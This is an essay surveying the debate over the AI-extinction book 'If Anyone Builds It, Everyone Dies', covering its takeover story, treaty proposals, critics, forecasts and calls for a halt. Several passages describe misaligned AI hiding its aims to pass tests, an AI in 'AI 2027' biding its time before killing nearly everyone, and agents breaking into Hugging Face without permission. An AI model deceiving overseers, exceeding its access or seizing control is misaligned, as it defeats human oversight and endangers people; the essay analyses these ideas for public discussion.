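A single story can't show how likely any of this is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the story strings together many improbable events, which makes the outcome very unlikely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that Sable, the story's AI, tries several routes at once and keeps backups, so one failed step wouldn't stop it. Neither argument establishes the real odds, but invented numbers show how much extra attempts could matter. If a plan has five steps, each with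 an 80% chance of success, it works about 33% of the time. If Sable gets two independent attempts at each step, it works about 82% of the time. But the attempts might not be independent, since a failed one could alert people and make the next harder.

Alexander objected instead to Sable's sudden jump from extra chips. As far as he knew, nothing like it existed, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had invented a technology that exactly justified their disagreement with more moderate people. In *AI 2027*, which he had worked on, AI systems gradually become misaligned over years of testing, and people hand them the economy because it makes business sense. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were still answering critics from 2005, who had insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI such access. His objection makes Sable's story more dramatic than it needs to be, but it doesn't make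 the danger smaller, because an AI that people willingly put in charge wouldn't need a virus to gain power.

### A treaty and an eight-chip threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to agree to stop AI progress worldwide, for decades if necessary. The main provisions are:

- It would be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips available in 2024 without international monitoring.
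- Governments would ban research that makes powerful AI possible with fewer chips.
- The countries in the agreement would enforce it against others, in the last resort by bombing data centres, even under threat of nuclear retaliation.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, without much detail, that people could use the time gained by halting AI development to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people work on AI safety. Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also written a draft treaty, whose Article V covers chip consolidation.

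The limit of eight applies to chips made for data centres, not those in home computers. Nvidia's H100, a common model in mid-2025, cost around $30,000, so eight of them cost about $240,000. The book's supplement refers to more than 100,000 chips for training a cutting-edge AI. Setting the limit so far below that number makes more sense for a regime meant to last decades. If, for illustration, better algorithms halved the number of chips needed each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take eight in about fourteen years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware, and monitoring only the largest data centres wouldn't satisfy them for long.

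### Is evolution a good guide to training?

The philosopher William MacAskill accepted in his review that the evolution analogy gives a layperson the gist of how training works, but thought it a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Developers are trying to make models that still behave as intended in unfamiliar situations, he argued, whereas evolution involved no such effort to keep creatures maximising their offspring in new surroundings. Developers can test a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up, and adjust it throughout training. They can also look inside it to some extent, and train against a general desire for power, which evolution often favoured.

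The post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* makes the related objection that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Gradient descent is the training method that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its results. Breeders choose animals with a purpose in mind, and dogs did turn out mostly friendly to people.

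In addition to the analogy, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the complications of building such a system, some of which they expect to appear only after it has thought for a long time, corrected itself or built other AIs. They write that if all the complications showed up early and had easy solutions, they would only be warning that everyone dies "if any fool builds it". Other defenders of the book add that nobody can convincingly test how an AI would behave if it had power over the whole world, because its behaviour without that power may not show what it would do with it.

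This reply explains why better tools might not be enough, but it doesn't show that they won't be. The analogy with human evolution is good evidence that training towards a target doesn't automatically produce a mind that wants it. It is much weaker evidence that nearly every attempt will end in extinction, because human evolution is a single example and had no designer checking the results.

### Do today's models count as evidence?

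Collier argued that Yudkowsky and Soares use current AI as evidence only when it supports their case. They cite Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and then sent jealous, angry replies. But developers largely fixed this behaviour. When she wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and its replies were very rarely openly hostile. She added that today's models learn from human writing, so their failures tend to have familiar causes. Flattering chatbots, for example, increase engagement, which makes money.

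Her historical point is sharper. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to build AI by hand, and he predicted that its values would warp as it rapidly improved itself. Developers instead grew AI through training, and he and Soares now give that as a reason to expect alien values. If the conclusion was the same under both methods, the book's chapter on how modern AI works must support the argument less than it seems to.

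Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one will behave, because an AI that can't defeat people has good reason to behave well whatever its goals. Yudkowsky has since compared this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. Collier concedes that techniques that worked on a small model from 2023 may not work on much more capable ones.

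Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned system could fake it. As an invented example, suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment to about 83%. If it can hide its aims and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to about 51%. The two sides disagree about how often a misaligned model would pass. Optimists think developers can still catch most bad aims, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will lose this ability at about the time it matters most.

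It is hard to see which observation of a weak system would ever change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this criticism in its title. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair. It would be more damaging if weaker systems always behaved well, but they don't. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a reason not to judge AI only by how polite it is in conversation.

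### Can people correct mistakes along the way?

Most researchers who share the book's basic worry but disagree with it expect to learn from successive systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the path to superintelligence offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them. Collier thought the claim that humanity gets only one try depends on a sudden leap in capability. She expected more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She complained that the introduction has only two sentences on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go abruptly from below human level to far above it.

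Yudkowsky responded that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had used too extreme a term for the leap she meant, but she still thought the book's core premise required a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky published a long essay on the subject, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He argues that a project can allow many small corrections and still allow only one overall attempt. His examples are two space probes and a war:

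- NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander so that they could update its software from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its failing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA lost it for good.
- The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity. No test on the ground could reproduce those conditions exactly.
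- France prepared for a German invasion for years, and many of its soldiers fought many separate battles. But it had only one chance to get the Maginot Line right, and when German forces came through the Ardennes in 1940 the country fell.

Each case counters a different reason for optimism. Viking 1 shows that the means of correction can itself break, the Mars Observer shows that testing can miss what matters, and the Maginot Line shows that a gradual process can still move too fast for anyone to use what they learn. The parallel argument about AI is that researchers can experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, then have to rely on the results for systems that could. On this view, even if capability rises smoothly, the break Collier asks for comes from the change in what an AI could get away with.

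That seems right, and it answers the claim that gradual progress *guarantees* a second chance. But most of the people Yudkowsky was arguing with don't claim this. One commenter replied that they accept there is a first critical attempt but think earlier experiments will help with it, so the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from those experiments will carry over. The essay doesn't estimate how much. MacAskill made a similar point about the book in the comments on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's defenders had explained that they consider present research insufficient, not irrelevant, and MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it was insufficient.

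The comparison with space probes doesn't show that extinction is nearly certain either, since Yudkowsky himself writes that NASA's launches succeed more often than not. A project with those odds would still be an outrageous gamble with everyone's lives. His case for near-certainty also needs his claim that AI developers are less like NASA than like medieval alchemists, because they have recipes that work but no theory of why. He compares asking them for a safe superintelligence to asking aerospace engineers for a contagious virus that makes people immortal. Someone who thinks researchers understand current models moderately well will put the risk much lower.

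Gradual progress might also leave less time to respond than the word "gradual" suggests. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger acceleration at 10–20%. Even in his moderate case, institutions that now take years to respond would have to respond in months.

### Could a ban work?

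MacAskill thought a worldwide halt was extremely unlikely. He also thought it might do harm, because stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up and leave more competitors if development resumed. Collier reported that mainstream AI safety organisations consider such policies impossible to implement and expect they would wreck the global economy. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* opposed the goal itself, calling the book an extreme proposal to outlaw promising progress.

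In their supplement, the authors answer the practical objection, though they call their ideas a first draft. The supply chain for advanced chips is very concentrated: only the Dutch company ASML makes a key machine for producing them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips. The authors estimate that another country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce this supply chain. Large data centres also use as much electricity as a small city and are visible to satellites. One could be hidden inside a mountain and run on diesel generators, but 200,000 chips would need about twenty tank trucks of fuel every day.

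Research is harder to police. The authors think only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to make important advances in AI algorithms, though they admit the number could be much higher. They expect most would obey the law. They also concede that governments may eventually lose the ability to stop superintelligence, as chips spread and algorithms need fewer of them.

MacAskill's worry about competitors catching up applies mainly to a halt that leaves some countries out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a worldwide halt, and argues that governments would be much less likely to run secret projects if their leaders understood that they and their families would die as a result. That may be true, but it means the treaty works best once everyone already accepts the book's thesis. Alexander questioned how to get the major powers to want an agreement, not whether they could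 enforce one if they all wanted it. He found little beyond asking politicians to signal that they are open to a treaty and asking everyone else to protest, vote and spread the word.

MacAskill prefers to pursue many smaller measures at once, both technical and political, including ways to slow a rapid acceleration. He thinks this approach makes sense if the risk of an AI takeover is between 1% and 40%, and he puts the existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on what counts. He also thinks the book's message can do damage. He once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but got nowhere because the person equated "AI safety" with stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea. Another commenter asked how these smaller measures could add up to several decades' delay or to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone. That question is hard to answer if the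 book's estimate of the risk is right, but at MacAskill's estimate, measures that each help a bit are very valuable.

### Reception

The book sold well at first. According to Mowshowitz, it reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart and second in the UK. Kris Yotam's wiki says it appeared on the New York Times Best Seller list of 5 October 2025. The publisher's description quotes the blogger Tim Urban, who wrote that the book "may prove to be the most important book of our time".

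Reviewing the book in the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025) noted that many predicted catastrophes never came, and that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he added that an overconfident, serial doom-monger can still be right. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, the book should be a wake-up call but is a chore to read. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that the only question that mattered was whether the central claim was true.

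Many sympathetic readers thought the claim too strong. Mowshowitz strongly recommended the book but wrote in his *Book Review* that he would add "probably" before "dies". Shlegeris and Bensinger, who works at MIRI, argued about this in an exchange that Bensinger posted under his reply to MacAskill. Bensinger believed that critics such as MacAskill agreed with MIRI on what mattered most, including extensive monitoring of computing power and the possible need for a halt. Whether the risk was 20–50% or far higher seemed much less important to him. Shlegeris agreed that the weaker claims were the ones that mattered for decisions, but said reviewers were entitled to judge the book on its claim of near-certain extinction because Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build the book around it.

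The physicist Michael Nielsen gave the book five stars despite seeing significant holes in its central argument. His main objection, as Mowshowitz reports it, was that even a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted would be extremely destabilising at best, and fatal at worst. If so, solving alignment wouldn't be enough to make superintelligence safe to build.

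## What the superintelligence premise changed in the debate over risk

People who warn of an AI catastrophe have to prove different things depending on the kind of AI they assume. Transformative AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. That revolution left most people far better off, so anyone who assumes transformative AI also has to argue that the change would end in disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a system that people couldn't overrule. It takes little further argument to conclude that such a system would cause disaster if it had the wrong aims, so people who reason this way mostly have to show that it is possible, near and likely to be misaligned.

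### The two arguments side by side

| | Argument from transformative AI | Argument from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did | A system so far ahead of the best people that nobody could overrule it |
| Why expect it | AI can do, or speed up, enough of the world's work | Such a system is possible, and developers are close to building one |
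| Why it does harm | People misuse it, or change outruns laws and institutions | Its aims conflict with human interests |
| Why nobody puts things right | The damage is too great or too fast for institutions that still have power | The system can stop anyone who tries |

People who argue that superintelligence is dangerous don't have to predict how employers, parliaments or armies would respond to AI, or assume that anyone would use it maliciously. They can also dismiss the reply that societies have always adapted to new technology in the end, because adapting means correcting mistakes and, in their argument, a superintelligent system would prevent that.

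The superintelligence premise makes some familiar replies much weaker. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says the doom argument sounds much more plausible when "save humanity" replaces "destroy humanity". AI might help someone design a deadly virus, for instance, but it might also help others design a universal vaccine. This is a good answer to someone worried about transformative AI, because people direct the tools in both cases, but it is a poor one if nobody can direct the system, because then the system's aims determine whether anyone gets a vaccine.

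People who argue from superintelligence have to defend several claims about a machine that nobody has built. The easiest to overlook is that being much cleverer than people is enough to overpower them. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, lists this as the first of his propositions: a system with enough intelligence relative to its rivals gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead sufficient for world domination. The critique points out that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. It is therefore hard to say how big a lead would be enough.

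Bostrom has often made the point with gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison conveys helplessness without identifying which abilities would put us in the gorillas' position. Someone still has to explain what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who resist. The objection is fair when applied to the short version of the argument given on podcasts. Stories such as Sable's are attempts to supply the missing steps, but they can only show that those steps are conceivable.

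An argument that starts from lesser AI does not need most of these claims. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) describes how "savant software", far below superintelligence, could speed up biological engineering, which is largely a search through possibilities. Eventually one capable fanatic might be able to end civilisation. The paper adds that the more dangerous biotechnology becomes, the less extra risk superintelligence brings. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone in any world that lasted long enough to build it, and an engineered disease had a 40% chance of ending civilisation first, superintelligence would add only 6 percentage points of risk. The total risk would be 46%, compared with 10% without the disease.

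### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Two widely read forecasts show how assuming superintelligence changes predictions of economic impact. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler". As *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* recounts, he wrote that predicting AGI by 2027 only required extending straight lines on a graph.

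Cotra's forecasts had ended with transformative AI. Aschenbrenner treated AGI as the point where events speed up, because a huge number of AGI systems could take over AI research and make perhaps a decade of progress in a year. In his account, growth and revenue matter mainly because they pay for the computing power needed to reach AGI.

"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, goes further. In its "race" ending, a superintelligent AI bides its time while people come to believe that its developers have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and the Dow Jones index passes one million, about 20 times its level in November 2026. The AI then covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, according to the passages quoted by Pinker (2026),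 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

The world in this scenario would pass any reasonable test for transformative AI while people were still alive. Impact milestones arrive late, and here they are also misleading, because the boom helps the AI gain trust and resources. The scenario doesn't show that a boom is evidence of danger, since an aligned system might produce the same boom.

The title has also caused some confusion about dates. At the time of publication, the project's members called 2027 their most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Pinker noted in November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away. This is a reasonable criticism of the forecast for AI's abilities, but the extinction in the story comes three years later.

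### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, was by then in a long public argument with Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027". Alexander had challenged him to a debate on X on 20 September 2026. Six days later Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios were preposterous.

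Pinker's main objection is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can know only what observation and experiment reveal.

Alexander replied in an open letter of his own with a deliberately simple argument. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will overtake people. He accepted that progress will eventually level off but saw no reason why it should do so just below human level. He also reminded Pinker that in 2022 GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then one more. Pinker, by Alexander's account,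 didn't expect bigger models to become generally smarter, but GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem.

Alexander also cited evidence that abilities rise together. Psychologists have found a general factor behind different mental abilities in humans, and similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He wrote that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a single factor that explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Today's models are still much better at some tasks than others, but he expects them to keep improving until they surpass people even at the tasks the models do worst.

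Alexander compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which claims to prove that machines can never be bigger than people because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, is long but not tall. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. Alexander argued that "intelligent" is likewise usable in extreme cases, even though it is vague in close ones.

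Alexander seems right that machines could overtake people without anyone first settling what intelligence is. But ranking systems is easier than measuring the distances between them. A general factor shows that some models are ahead of others at nearly everything, but not how far the next model will get. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly objects that Aschenbrenner's school grades work as a measure only if the distance from preschool to high school lies along one dimension. Pinker's objection therefore weakens confident predictions of when superintelligence will arrive more than it weakens the claim that superintelligence is possible.

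The correlations also have little bearing on Pinker's point about experiments. A cleverer system might need fewer experiments, but it would still need some. In *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, the writer Richard Hanania had discussed with Pinker the related idea that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Both limits are plausible, but they protect people only if they take effect before a system can outmanoeuvre its overseers, and nobody knows whether they would.

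Pinker also objects that scenarios such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assume a system that fanatically pursues one goal, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a summary of The Decoder's report on his letter. Bostrom's reply is his "instrumental convergence" thesis, which holds that resources and self-improvement help with almost any goal, so a system could seek them without wanting power for its own sake. This is a better reply to the point about dominance than to the point about fanaticism, because a system with many competing aims, or one that stops when a job is done, has less reason to take over.

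Pinker did concede that he had underestimated language models and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. In his November reply, he called Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) quotes that line in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* and observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want regulation without a ban. They differ more on policy than that suggests, because Alexander supports working towards a global pause.

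### Power, diffusion and equipment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They argue that power, the ability to change the world, matters more than intelligence, and that technologies gain influence only as fast as people find uses for them and organisations adopt them. An AI system needs access to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons before it can do much, and people can refuse access at each step.

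In *2023*, the policy writer Dean Ball takes "normal" to mean that AI fits the general pattern of past general-purpose technologies, which was wild and unpredictable but left people with influence over the outcome. He thinks AI will probably matter more than most of those technologies did, but he rejects the idea that some model could, simply by existing, change the world immediately and beyond human influence. He also complains that any doubt about whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing is met with the circular answer that it could because it is superintelligent.

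Ball is right about the circularity. A definition can't prove that a system could design a virus or persuade a general, so each ability needs its own evidence. But someone who fears superintelligence doesn't have to claim that it could do everything, only that it could get past the safeguards and people in its way.

Slow diffusion also offers less protection than it seems to, because adoption is faster in some places than in others. AI laboratories adopt their own tools quickly, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without permission. The diffusion objection is strongest against the scenario of a sudden takeover by a system that has barely left the laboratory. It is weaker if adoption is quick enough to give the system real power before anyone discovers its aims.

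Another proposal is to replace "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". The argument is that the usual evidence for superintelligence is faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge between copies. These are better equipment for the same kinds of thinking, just as a crane is more powerful than a person but still only lifts things. On this view, the danger is familiar dysfunction at much greater speed and scale. For example, HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, needed only conflicting instructions and control of life support to kill its crew.

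The distinction matters less to the risk argument than the proposal implies. Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence are ordinary thinking with better equipment, and he defines the general term by performance, so a super-equipped system could qualify. The proposal does challenge the idea of thoughts that humans could never understand, on the grounds that experts can explain anything to a motivated learner with enough time. But overseers may not have enough time. If an AI proposes a plan that would take a person 50 years to understand, they can't check it before deciding whether to approve it.

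Supporters of the term "super-equipped" also hope it would make people less fatalistic, because researchers can study familiar faults in the systems they already have. This research is sensible whichever term people use.

### Does talk of inevitability serve the builders?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025), who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, asks who benefits from talk of superintelligence more than he disputes what it could do. He points out that "the loudest prophets" of superintelligence, such as Altman and Elon Musk, are building the systems they warn about. He argues that the warnings make them seem indispensable, and that the role they claim requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated authority.

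O'Sullivan also thinks the subject draws attention away from present harms, such as algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers and automated targeting in war. His best evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its most forceful obligations on developers of very large models. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, concentrated on extreme risks. If he is right, the superintelligence premise affects which problems governments work on long before anyone knows whether the premise is true.

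The argument returned after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argued that journalists believed insiders too readily, assuming that the people making the technology must know best, and either ignored the critics or labelled them sceptics.

But the fear extends well beyond a few chief executives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5–10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the average answer was between 15% and 20%. Some who have raised the alarm have also made sacrifices to do so. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon has pledged to donate his equity,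 according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

Neither fact shows that the fear is correct. AI researchers share a professional culture with the executives, and a survey of their opinions is poor evidence about a machine nobody has built. But the survey does count against the idea that the fear is chiefly a sales technique, and a warning can be true even if executives profit from it.

O'Sullivan's criticism is strongest on inevitability, but the argument from superintelligence doesn't depend on it, because a system can be possible and near without being inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Alexandr Wang's warning in November by calling for a pause and a ban on artificial superintelligence. She accepted that the danger was close but concluded that development should stop, unlike a company that says it has to keep building.

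### Bostrom's case for going ahead

People can also accept that superintelligence is possible and dangerous and still want it fairly soon. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does.

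His simplest model counts only the interests of people alive today. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than the 40 years people would otherwise have as long as *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be about 33%.

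Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk, but some of them die before the launch. A simplified calculation of this tradeoff assumes a 50% initial risk of catastrophe and a 2.5% yearly risk of death from other causes, and counts only the life people gain after a successful launch.

| How much the risk of catastrophe falls each year | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
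| By 2% of its current level | Now |
| By 10% | After about nine years |
| By 50% | After about four years |

The longest waits come when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast, which matches the pattern in Bostrom's fuller model. If progress is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and if it is very fast, most of the improvement comes early. Bostrom's recommended delays are usually under ten years, and they lengthen if people care less about the distant future. If risk is very high and there is almost no safety progress, he recommends never launching.

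In many of the cases he considers, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, found the conclusions of Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances and called them accelerationist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, listed it under the heading "A Very Bad Paper". The model counts human extinction as the early deaths of people now living and gives no weight to anyone who might have been born later, which is a central difficulty. Bostrom ended his 2014 book by naming the reduction of existential risk as the main moral priority, at least from an impersonal perspective. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the forum version of the paper, he wrote that he had planned to analyse that perspective too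 but had left it for future work.

One defence rests on the fact that governments already care little about people who may live thousands of years from now. But most parents would probably object to a policy with a 90% chance of killing their children, whatever it did to average life expectancy. Averages also hide how likely the worst outcome is. Launching passes Bostrom's simplest test even at a 96% risk that nobody survives to enjoy the extra centuries. The model is useful for showing that delay leads to deaths, but much less useful for deciding how large a risk is acceptable.

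### Should one company or country stop alone?

In November 2026, Alexander started a dispute among people who already agreed that a global pause would be best. He criticised a strategy he named SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), under which companies and countries worried about alignment should stop even if others carry on, and worried employees should quit even if they work on safety. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a long reply defending much of what Alexander attacked.

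Alexander divides the options into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. Plan C would succeed if ordinary safety techniques sufficed until AI systems could take over alignment research. This is more likely if the leading companies employ people who care about alignment. By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander considers Plan A the best option but doubts it will happen. He fears that if careful companies and employees leave the field, they will wreck Plan C for a slightly better chance at Plan A.

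Whether that trade is worthwhile depends largely on how good Plan C is. Suppose, for illustration, that unilateral stopping raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to 15%, that people have a 95% chance of survival with a pause, and that stopping reduces their chance of survival without a pause by a fifth. If Plan C would otherwise give people a 70% chance of survival, stopping lowers their overall chance from about 73% to 62%. If Plan C would otherwise give them only a 10% chance, stopping raises their overall chance from about 19% to 21%.

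The people involved disagree widely about the risk. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and thinks a very good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, in an exchange with him that Mowshowitz reproduces, called it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is unsure, but he sees several ways the risk could exceed 90%. The techniques might fail, the laboratories might carry them out badly, or people might solve alignment and then do something fatal with the result.

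Mowshowitz also disputes Alexander's assumption about what stopping does. He expects that reasonable forms of it, including public resignations, would help a global pause and might well help Plan C too. He also has a moral objection that doesn't depend on these probabilities. Alexander's argument relies partly on the claim that others will build the dangerous thing anyway, and Mowshowitz rejects that as an excuse for helping to build it. Still, he thinks their practical differences are smaller than they look, and he denies that most people in their circles support SURA.

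### Would an aligned superintelligence still take over?

Most of the arguments so far concern a system with the wrong aims. Some people who accept the premise think an aligned superintelligence would also end human control, because people would have good reasons to stop using the control they had.

Suppose a government consults an aligned superintelligence on every major decision, and the system is right in 19 of every 20 disagreements. Ministers will probably make things worse each time they overrule it. Voters will notice that a rival government does better by following the advice, so the ministers can keep their veto for decades and never dare to use it.

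Some plans for the future rely heavily on this kind of deference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers, as a sceptical response to its own case for wider preparation, the view that alignment is the only problem people have to prepare for now. On this view, work on other problems is wasted if superintelligence is misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence can solve them itself. The response is weak for problems that arise before superintelligence does, and for problems that require people to decide what they want before asking a machine to bring it about. The question of who should control the system is a problem of both kinds.

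Bostrom hopes that an aligned superintelligence would advise on world-scale decisions, help to prevent wars and "generally steer or stabilize" dangerous developments. This would amount to a handover only if people could not later change their minds. After machines had run a society's economy and defence for a generation, there might be no one left who knew how to take over.

In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz used the word "handoverism" for willingness to give the future to AI, and was glad that many people had said they opposed it. But to him the known alternatives look even worse once a superintelligence exists. Limiting it would mean giving up much of what people built it for, and sharing it among many owners would leave them competing to delegate more to it. He concludes that it makes little sense to keep trying to build a superintelligence when there is no good plan even for an aligned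 one. Ball, who rejects the doom argument, is also against handing the future to AIs, so opposition to a handover doesn't depend on expecting doom.

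## Public statements calling for a halt

Since March 2023, researchers, public figures and AI company employees have signed a series of short appeals about how fast AI should develop. The Future of Life Institute organised the only two that call for a halt. In March 2023 it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and in October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The other appeals call for attention, preparation or a slower pace. Apart from Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter, the heads of the leading AI companies have backed only appeals that don't call for a halt.

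| Appeal | What triggers action | Who must act | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refuse | The passing of at least six months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nothing specific | Nobody in particular | Nothing to end |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not stated, though a prohibition implies governments | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public buy-in |
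| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it prepares for automated AI research | The US government, with other countries | Not stated |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | AI that speeds up the building of AI | Companies, then democratic governments, then all major powers | No date; safety work has to catch up |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | A much more capable model, or one that passes a threshold without matching safeguards | The US Congress and an expert agency | 60 to 90 days for each model, or longer if the agency decides |

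### The two statements of 2023

The pause letter came out within weeks of GPT-4's release. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it, but according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Musk was the only AI company leader who did. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley ignored the request.

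The letter set a clear end date but left the trigger vague, because it didn't explain how to measure whether a system was "more powerful" than GPT-4. It also called for every leading laboratory to give up its next product. Three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the extra months well. He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the letter also called for time for governments to set up oversight, which didn't require more capable models.

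Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts already shared them. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign without changing any plans, and did, because the statement contains no call to stop, slow down or report anything.

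### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its second call for a halt on 22 October 2025. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

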